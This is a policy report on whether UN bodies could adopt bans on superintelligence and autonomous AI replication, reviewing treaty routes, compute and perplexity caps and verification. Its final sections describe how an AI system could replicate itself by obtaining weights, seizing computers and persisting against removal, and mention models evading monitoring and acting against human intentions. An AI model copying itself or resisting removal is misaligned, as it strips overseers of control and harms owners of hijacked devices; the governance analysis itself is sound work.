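# United Nations bodies as venues for limits on superintelligence and autonomous AI replication

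## What UN bodies can decide about AI

Since 2024, the 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) have adopted several resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI) through the UN General Assembly ("the Assembly") and created two bodies solely for AI. These are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel"), a group of 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Dialogue"), a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. Campaigners and some governments want the UN's members to go much further and agree to a worldwide ban on building superintelligent AI and on AI that can copy itself and run without human permission. Whether any of these bodies could set such rules depends first on what each has the legal power to decide.

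A red line is a limit on AI that states agree nobody may cross under any circumstances. It can concern what a system can do or how people use it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China currently build most of it, so those two countries are the "developer states". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026, however, the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so a US official who discusses rules for it may mean ordinary chatbots. Autonomous replication is an AI system copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running without human authorisation.

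### The Assembly's powers

Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, covers the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote. Under Article 10, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to the members or to the Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security. Articles 11 to 14 describe its powers on particular subjects. The Assembly may recommend principles for disarmament and the regulation of armaments. It may also start studies and make recommendations to encourage "the progressive development of international law and its codification". This power is the most natural basis for work on a new treaty. The Assembly may also recommend measures for any situation it thinks likely to harm the general welfare.

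The General Assembly could debate a ban on superintelligence at any time, but it cannot impose one. Its resolutions are recommendations without legal force for member states, as the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains, and only the Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind them. Under Article 11 of the UN Charter, the Assembly must refer a question of peace and security to the Council when it calls for action.

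The Assembly also has two stronger powers. Under Article 17, it approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members. A state that falls two full years behind on its payments can lose its vote. Under Article 22, the Assembly may create any subsidiary organs it thinks necessary, such as a committee to negotiate a treaty or an office to monitor AI development. Such an organ could not force a state to admit inspectors to a data centre, because the Assembly cannot delegate a power it lacks.

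Under Article 18, "important questions", including the budget and recommendations on international peace and security, need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Everything else needs a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes. A ban on superintelligence would need two thirds if its sponsors present it as a security measure, but could pass by a simple majority if they present it as a text about technology and development.

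States avoid voting if they can. They adopt roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions by consensus, meaning without a vote because no state formally objects. A single delegation can deny consensus. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to the Assembly's procedure, explains that sponsors then weaken their text to win over objectors, but can call a vote, win it and take back the concessions if an objector holds out too long. Neither the United States nor China can therefore stop the Assembly from adopting a resolution on red lines. But states are less likely to carry out a recommendation they did not vote for, and these two limits depend mostly on what the developer states do.

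### How a text becomes a resolution

A member state, or the Assembly's president, writes and submits a draft. The UN's staff translate it into six languages and circulate it, normally at least a day before any decision. Most drafts go first to one of six Main Committees, where every member has a seat. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, the First Committee handles disarmament and international security, the Second economic and financial matters, and the Sixth legal ones. If the draft would cost money, the Secretary-General must supply an estimate before the vote. The committee decides by simple majority, whatever the subject, and then recommends adoption to the plenary, the formal meeting of the full Assembly.

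A draft on peace and security could therefore pass in committee and still fail in plenary, where it needs a two-thirds majority. In November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That is a simple majority but 12 votes short of two thirds. The plenary was due to take up the draft in December, as Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported. Sponsors can also skip the committees and bring a text straight to plenary, as happened with the resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue.

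### Which instruments bind whom

The General Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, but it can give binding instructions to the UN's own staff and organs. Much of what it achieves comes from such instructions, which set up bodies and commission reports.

A declaration is a statement of principles, often adopted as a resolution or attached to one. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, international bodies usually approve declarations without states signing and ratifying them. However, a document called a declaration can also be a binding treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the example of the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which the United Kingdom and China intended to be binding. It also notes that provisions of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have later become binding as customary law,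 which forms when states consistently follow a practice they regard as obligatory. Supporters of a declaration on AI red lines could hope for something similar, though customary law forms slowly compared with the pace of AI development.

A mandate to negotiate is a resolution that starts talks on a text. It names the subject and who will run the talks, and it may set a deadline. The UN must then organise the talks, but no state has to accept the resulting text.

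A treaty is the instrument that can bind states, and it does so in stages:

- *Adoption* fixes the wording. The Assembly can adopt a treaty text by resolution, as it did with the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, or a special conference can do it, by two thirds of the states voting unless they choose another rule.
- *Signature*, where ratification is to follow, shows willingness to continue. The state does not yet have to comply, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
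- *Ratification* is the state's consent to be bound, usually after approval at home.
- *Entry into force* is the moment the treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. The text sets the condition, commonly a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes with the requirement that particular states be among them.

If the General Assembly adopted a treaty against superintelligence by 190 votes to 2, the two states that voted against it could decline to join and would not be bound by it. Even a state that joins can try to exempt itself from particular provisions through a reservation, unless the treaty prohibits reservations or the exemption would contradict the treaty's purpose. The drafters of a rule meant to hold in all circumstances would presumably want to prohibit reservations.

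### The Security Council and Resolution 1540

The Security Council can bind states to a rule they have not consented to, because Article 25 of the United Nations Charter commits all members to carry out its decisions. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. Both developer states therefore hold a veto.

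The Security Council has used this power to make a general rule about dangerous technology. *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and invoked Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that deals with such threats. It requires all states to refrain from helping non-state actors get these weapons, and to pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, possess or transfer them. States must also account for sensitive materials, guard them, police their borders and control exports. The Council set up a committee of its members to follow progress and called on every state to report to the committee within six months.

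Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that this route was faster than treaty-making, but warned that its success would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive states could secure implementation worldwide. The route is attractive for AI because private companies build most frontier systems, and a resolution on the same model could oblige every government to outlaw the training of superintelligent AI by companies on its territory.

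Resolution 1540 is an imperfect model for limits on AI. It restrains only non-state actors, which the Council defined as individuals or entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Governments' own weapons programmes fall outside it, and an AI company working under a government contract or licence might argue that it does too. The resolution also relied on existing law. The Council left three weapons treaties untouched and used treaties and national control lists to define the materials to be controlled. No treaty on superintelligence or autonomous AI replication exists, so the Council would have to write the definitions itself. The United States, which holds a veto, produced the draft of Resolution 1540, and the five permanent members debated it among themselves for months before they opened it to the ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security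 Council Resolution 1540*. Washington and Beijing would have to at least tolerate a comparable text on AI from the start.

### Resolution 79/325: the Panel and the Dialogue

The two AI bodies come from the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a set of commitments on digital technology that the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Under the Compact's fifth objective, on AI, member states committed to establishing a scientific panel and starting a global dialogue. They asked the Assembly's president to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to work out the terms. This mandate to negotiate covered only the design of the two institutions. The fifth objective does not prohibit any kind of AI.

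The negotiations ended on 26 August 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

Paragraphs 1 to 3 deal with the Panel. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 of them to the Assembly, which appoints them. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and UN employees are ineligible. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the developer states can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them.

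The Panel's main duty is to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also issue shorter thematic briefs. It presents the report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel could find that the evidence points to a serious danger of losing control over superintelligent systems, but it could not recommend that states ban them. The Panel synthesises existing research, and the resolution does not entitle it to inspect a company's models or demand unpublished data. This is a real handicap because a few laboratories hold much of the relevant evidence.

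Paragraphs 4 to 8 set up the Dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions, so that AI serves the UN's development goals and narrows digital divides between and within countries. Of the seven subjects the Assembly listed, safe, secure and trustworthy AI comes first and human oversight sixth; the others include help for developing countries, human rights and open-source models. A red line would fit under either safety or oversight, but the list does not mention prohibitions. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, companies, universities and civil society groups can take part alongside governments if accredited.

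The ordinary outcome is a summary by the two co-chairs, which governments do not negotiate line by line or adopt. Paragraph 8 of the resolution provides for a slightly stronger outcome from the second Dialogue, planned for May 2027 in New York. Its co-chairs are to consult governments in order to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". This is the only provision in the resolution under which states are meant to agree on substance. It does not rule out a red line as one of the understandings, but their stated use is as an input to further discussion.

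In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta (2026) of the research group Digital Futures Lab argue that a central weakness is the UN's lack of explicit authority to turn these talks into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosures and "enforceable red lines", though under the text of resolution 79/325 it could at most propose them. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that the co-chairs of the first meeting presented the Dialogue as a way to connect existing initiatives, and that UN officials stressed it would complement these rather than centralise governance.

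The preamble restricts both bodies to non-military AI, and this restriction tightened over successive drafts. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. In the third revision, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth revision, of 17 July 2025, confined the work of both bodies to "the non-military domain", and the final text kept that limit. Neither body can therefore properly work on a rule covering armed forces, although people can still raise the subject. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke about "killer robots" at the first Dialogue, as Johnson reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The restriction leaves a serious gap for both proposed limits, because a superintelligent or self-copying system would be just as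 dangerous in a military laboratory. The Assembly itself is under no such restriction.

The Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources", and the Assembly invites voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly may consider whether either body should continue when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

### From these bodies to a binding prohibition

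The steps from a Panel report to a treaty in force would be roughly as follows. "None" means that neither the Compact nor resolution 79/325 provides for that step.

| Step | Who would act | Existing mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence of danger | The Panel | Paragraph 1, non-military AI only |
| Discuss it and write a summary | The Dialogue and its co-chairs | Paragraphs 4 and 7, non-military AI only |
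| Agree common understandings | Governments, with the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue | Paragraph 8, non-military AI only |
| Review the Compact and both bodies | The Assembly, from September 2027 | The Compact and paragraph 12 |
| Declare a red line, without legal force | The Assembly | None, but the Charter allows it |
| Open negotiations on a treaty | The Assembly, or a group of states | None, but the Charter allows the Assembly to do it |
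| Settle definitions, the prohibition and verification (how states check on each other) | A negotiating committee or conference | None |
| Adopt the text and open it for signature | The Assembly or a conference | None |
| Sign and ratify | Each state for itself | None; each state decides |
| Check compliance after entry into force | A body that the treaty would create or name | None |

The existing mandates do not include writing rules. The General Assembly could authorize negotiations on rules with one resolution, without waiting for the Panel or the Dialogue to finish its work. It could also give the negotiators authority to cover military AI. The Security Council could bypass most of the bodies in the table if no permanent member vetoed the decision.

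The timetable is also slow. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal, asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Under resolution 79/325, the common understandings are due at the Dialogue in May 2027, and the review they are meant to inform cannot begin until September 2027.

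## The proposed ban on superintelligence

Campaigners, researchers and AI companies have written the best-known proposals for limiting superintelligence. Some proposals would have governments ban it until it can be built safely, while others would let developers approach it in controlled steps. Both kinds of rule would apply to systems that nobody has built yet, so it is hard to say what an inspector would measure.

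### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, at a UN meeting marking the organisation's 80th anniversary. The French Center for AI Safety, a policy non-profit called The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, organised it. The signatories warn that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and that people may find it increasingly hard to control. They urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

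The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's website now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Some signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hold senior posts at frontier AI companies. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign at the launch.

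The Global Call's organisers give ten examples of possible red lines but leave the choice and definitions to scientists and diplomats. Six of the examples concern how people use AI, such as letting it make nuclear launch decisions or using it for mass surveillance, and four concern what AI systems can do, such as helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

None of the ten would ban superintelligence. The two closest would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. A government could adopt all ten and still let a company build superintelligence, as long as humans approved each step and could still shut the system down immediately.

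Some early readers objected to this gap. The organisers replied that a red line should catch the precursors of superintelligence, which is why they had included self-improvement. That answers only part of the objection, because a company whose staff sign off every round of AI-led research would not break the rule. Other readers wanted the text to mention human extinction. The organisers had left the word out because they expected that most of the heads of state and organisations would otherwise refuse to sign. Some also objected to the campaign's use of the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, because the convention had no means of verification and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The organisers agreed that this was a weakness and said it was why they had asked for verification and enforcement. They favour an inspectorate modelled on the International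 Atomic Energy Agency.

Transformer doubted that the appeal would change much in practice, mainly because of American opposition. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had said that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation. The organisers answer that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. This gives both developer states a good reason to want an agreement if they believe the danger is real and near, but it does not show that they believe this.

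The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves the forum open, but its organisers suggested a route through all three UN bodies. The Panel would publish a brief on red lines that are technically clear and verifiable. The Dialogue would consult scientists, companies and civil society and record a set of red lines in an outcome document in July 2026. The Assembly would then take up a resolution by the end of the year welcoming those lines and inviting negotiations. The organisers also suggest that a group of willing states could start treaty talks through a joint ministerial statement, without the Assembly.

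Either outcome would only have opened negotiations, so the campaign's timetable stopped short of the enforceable agreement demanded in its text. The route also relied heavily on the two new bodies, although the Panel may not prescribe policy and the first Dialogue could produce only a summary by its co-chairs.

In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement. The campaign has had contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in its first six months. According to the organisers, participants in every workshop independently identified the same six areas of risk, including loss of control. This is modest evidence of convergence, because the campaign convened the workshops itself. Agreeing on a subject of concern is also much easier than agreeing on the wording of a prohibition.

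### The Statement on Superintelligence

A month after the Global Call, a different group of public figures explicitly asked for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organised the appeal. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

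The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, but a list of open letters on the Institute's main website has shown 134,015, so the true number is unclear.

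The Statement's signatories name no forum, deadline or means of enforcement. Strictly speaking, they want a moratorium rather than a red line, because a red line holds under all circumstances and this prohibition would end once the two conditions were met. The prohibition covers development, which is more than some companies accept. Two weeks after the Statement, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. A company could follow that principle and still build such a system in its laboratory, which the signatories would prohibit.

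A treaty based on the Statement would have to specify who decides when the conditions are met. The Panel, the nearest thing the UN has to a judge of scientific consensus, could report whether specialists agree but could not recommend lifting a ban. Someone would also have to decide which scientists count toward that consensus. Many of those who know most about frontier systems work for the companies that want to build them, and excluding these scientists would remove much of the relevant expertise.

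"Public buy-in" is harder still. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. Those figures measure support for imposing a ban, whereas lifting it would require evidence that the public had come to support superintelligence. The Statement does not specify which public. If it means the world's population, no institution regularly collects its views. The Assembly could vote on the question, but its members are governments, some of them unelected, and each has one vote regardless of population.

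The rule for deciding when to lift the ban would matter as much as the evidence. If lifting it required consensus, one state could keep it in place indefinitely. If a majority could lift it, states that still thought superintelligence unsafe could lose its protection. If the two developer states decided alone, everyone else would have no say over a risk they share.

### A word with two meanings

Drafters would also have trouble with the word "superintelligence", which now has two meanings in American policy debate. In September 2026 a US executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. The same day, President Trump and several companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the term in the same broad sense. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.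 Two months after the order, OpenAI's leaders published a proposal about "superintelligence" in the older, narrow sense.

US officials could read a treaty ban on "superintelligence" as their own government uses the word, take it for a ban on all AI, including chatbots and medical software, and reject it for that reason. Governments could also sign a treaty on "safe Super Intelligence" that concerns ordinary products and present it as an answer to the campaigners. The capital letters and the space would do little to distinguish the two terms, because Arabic and Chinese, two of the Assembly's six languages, have no capital letters.

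Treaty drafters could remove the ambiguity by carefully defining "superintelligence", or they could avoid the word and describe the forbidden systems by some property. Either way, they would need a property that states can check.

### Why a ban must use proxies

The usual definition of superintelligence describes a finished system, so an inspector who used it as a test would find a violation only after someone had built what the ban was meant to prevent. The ban therefore has to restrict some earlier proxy for the danger, such as the computing power used in training, certain kinds of research, or the measured abilities of weaker models.

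Measured ability has no natural unit, although it looks like the most direct proxy. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the problem with school marks, where someone who scores six out of ten in mathematics is not 50% better at it than someone who scores four. Indices that combine many tests have the same weakness, since the distance between two scores depends on how their makers built the scale. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on a scale before a limit of "twice human ability" had any meaning.

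Another approach is to ban the process most likely to lead to superintelligence, which avoids having to define superintelligence itself. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting near Rome issued a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. They wanted measures to prevent fully automated self-improvement by AI systems that humans cannot monitor and halt (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Inspectors would still need a way to tell how far a company had automated its research.

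Any proxy will block some harmless work and allow some dangerous work. The size of this error is unknown for superintelligence because nobody knows how much computing power it would take to produce or what test score would indicate it.

### A draft treaty based on computing power

The most detailed attempt to write such a rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose researchers think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect that the halt might have to last decades.

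The central rule limits the amount of computation used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

These limits are low. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both models were available in 2025, and the training compute for each exceeds the upper limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. The reasoning is that the parties should start low while the dangerous level is unknown, because a limit set too high could be catastrophic.

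Verification depends on tracking chips, which are easier to follow than software because frontier training needs thousands of specialised processors from a concentrated supply chain. States would find existing chips through company reports, supply records, intelligence work, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They would then track new chips from the factory and check what the chips are used for. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

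The 16-chip rule would make a small hidden cluster a slow way to break the prohibition. Sixteen H100s would take roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, about half its peak speed with low-precision numbers. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. For training runs a little above that lower limit, the coalition would have to rely on developers asking for approval, or on someone reporting them.

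The draft would also require states to outlaw research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including some work on training algorithms, as well as research that would help people evade verification. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to enforce, since a few people can start developing a new algorithm on a whiteboard. They would also put legal limits on ordinary science.

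The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues want as few parties as possible to have a say in changes to the agreement, so that the council can act quickly. But they think the halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The coalition would offer other states security guarantees and access to permitted AI to persuade them to join, and would use sanctions to press reluctant states. As a last resort, it would disrupt a dangerous project.

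This is an argument for including every state without giving each one equal control. A state that gave up frontier AI would have to accept limits that two other governments could change. A treaty negotiated under the Assembly would give such states more influence over the terms, but more governments would have to agree to tighten the limits.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it did not exist in 2025.

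### How better algorithms erode the limit

A limit on training computation weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If training a model with a given ability takes *C* operations today, and that number falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes *C* ÷ *rᵗ*.

This example uses DeepSeek-R1 and assumes, for illustration, that the requirement falls threefold each year. The MIRI draft's fixed limits would then treat a new model of the same ability as follows.

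| Years after the treaty starts | FLOP needed | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 2 | 4.4 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval |
| 4 | 4.9 × 10²² | Allowed with approval |
| 6 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |

The prohibition stops covering this level of ability after about 15 months. By year six, the 16 chips that anyone is allowed to own could train such a model in about four days.

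DeepSeek-R1 is not dangerous in the treaty's sense, but the same arithmetic applies to a system that is. If superintelligence needed 10²⁷ FLOP today, a thousand times the upper limit, it would come within the limit in a little over six years. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous value every year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level at which the original draft requires any approval. The rule would then affect ordinary university laboratories as well as the large data centres it first covered.

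This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as computing. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the thousandfold margin would last about 17 years. The parties could also lower the limits after the agreement takes effect, but they would have to notice the progress first.

Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned AI laws were mostly based on the assumption that capability comes from larger pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Companies were already turning to "reasoning" models, which do more computation when they answer a question. A limit on training operations does not cover that computation.

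### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of the computation that went into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that companies use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

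Altman and Brockman want limits rather than a ban. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which developers could pass each limit once they had shown that their safeguards were good enough, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They addressed the companies, although Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

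Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece. If a passage has three words and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

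Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 becomes 1.39 and 2 becomes 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the mathematical breakthroughs. Small differences can therefore matter a great deal, and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which value. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

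Better algorithms weaken a limit on computation but not a limit on perplexity. If a new algorithm lets a company reach the same perplexity with a third of the computation, the model still counts as equally advanced. Developers can also track perplexity during training and stop before they cross the limit.

### Anthropic's objections

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that using perplexity as a limit had three drawbacks.

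One objection to a perplexity limit is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on an overall capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

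Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could train a model to have a worse loss without making it less capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable.

The remaining objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit could make models more dangerous at any given level of ability.

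Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would miss, by estimating how the scores of 19 reasoning models with published weights changed over time on a capability index at a fixed perplexity. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best openly available models overall. A perplexity cap would thus slow progress by half at most, with a plausible range of about a quarter to two thirds. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap led them to put more effort into other methods. Still, the result suggests that a perplexity limit would also erode, though more slowly than the frontier advances.

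An international rule would also be hard to apply because the companies' published numbers are not comparable. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Models also divide text into pieces differently, and changing the size of a model's vocabulary changes its perplexity. Ivanov corrected for this and tested every model on the same recent texts, so a tester with access to the models can solve the problem. For a treaty inspector to do the same, companies in both developer states would have to provide access to systems they now keep secret.

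Kaplan would keep perplexity as a measure, alongside a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last three are closer to what the campaigners fear but harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

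Some of these measures also require information about how a company works internally. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported how much of its research is done by AI and how well staff oversee AI agents. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its own risk teams'. A treaty that used such measures would need evaluators with similar access in American and Chinese companies, and both governments would have to consent to that access.

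## The proposed limit on autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is easier to describe than superintelligence because it is an act. But a treaty binds states, which regulate people and companies, so its drafters would have to decide whose conduct to forbid. The Global Call's example, one of at least four possible rules, would ban systems that can copy themselves without authorisation, even if they never do.

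### Four ways to write the rule

| Conduct forbidden | Who breaks the rule | How others would find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Building a system able to replicate | The developer, as soon as a model has the ability | Tests of the model |
| Permitting a system to replicate | Whoever instructs or authorises it | Instructions, logs and witnesses |
| Failing to prevent replication | The developer or operator, and perhaps a state that leaves copies running | Audits of safeguards, or an investigation after an escape |
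| Releasing weights that make replication possible | Whoever publishes the weights | The publication itself, plus tests of the model |

Suppose a company in one country publishes a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone run it. A student in a second country uses the model to manage servers, and the model copies itself, unprompted, onto home devices in a third. The company broke the rule against building when it trained a model that could copy itself, and the rule against release when it published the weights. The student neither built nor released the model and did not permit the copying, but may have failed to prevent it. The third country's government might have to clean up devices whose owners don't know anything is wrong.

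The rule against building systems that can replicate would apply earliest and is probably the hardest to accept. Replication uses ordinary computer administration skills, such as renting servers, moving files and installing software, so a ban on the ability could amount to a ban on capable AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer.

Autonomous replication is usually defined as replication without human authorisation. If the rule against permitting it used this definition unchanged, the treaty would not cover a criminal who releases a self-spreading AI on purpose, because the criminal has authorised the replication. Drafters would have to say whose authorisation counts, presumably including that of the people who own the receiving computers. They would also need an exception for researchers who ask models to replicate in sealed test environments.

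A duty to prevent replication needs a standard of care. Without one, a company would be either guilty after every escape, however careful it had been, or innocent as long as it had some safeguard in place. The rule against releasing weights is much easier to check, because a release is public. But a breach can't be remedied, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

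### What replication requires

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, divides replication into four parts:

- *Obtaining the weights.* Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model would have to get a very large file out of its developer's servers.
- *Obtaining computing resources.* The system has to rent computers, which takes money and an account, or take over someone else's.
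- *Copying onto those resources.* It must transfer the files, install the necessary software and start the model.
- *Persisting.* The copy must keep running when people try to remove it.

All four parts have to work in sequence and without detection, so a failure in any one stops the replication. If a system had an independent 60% chance of completing each part, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). For copies to multiply, each one must on average produce more than one lasting copy before somebody removes it.

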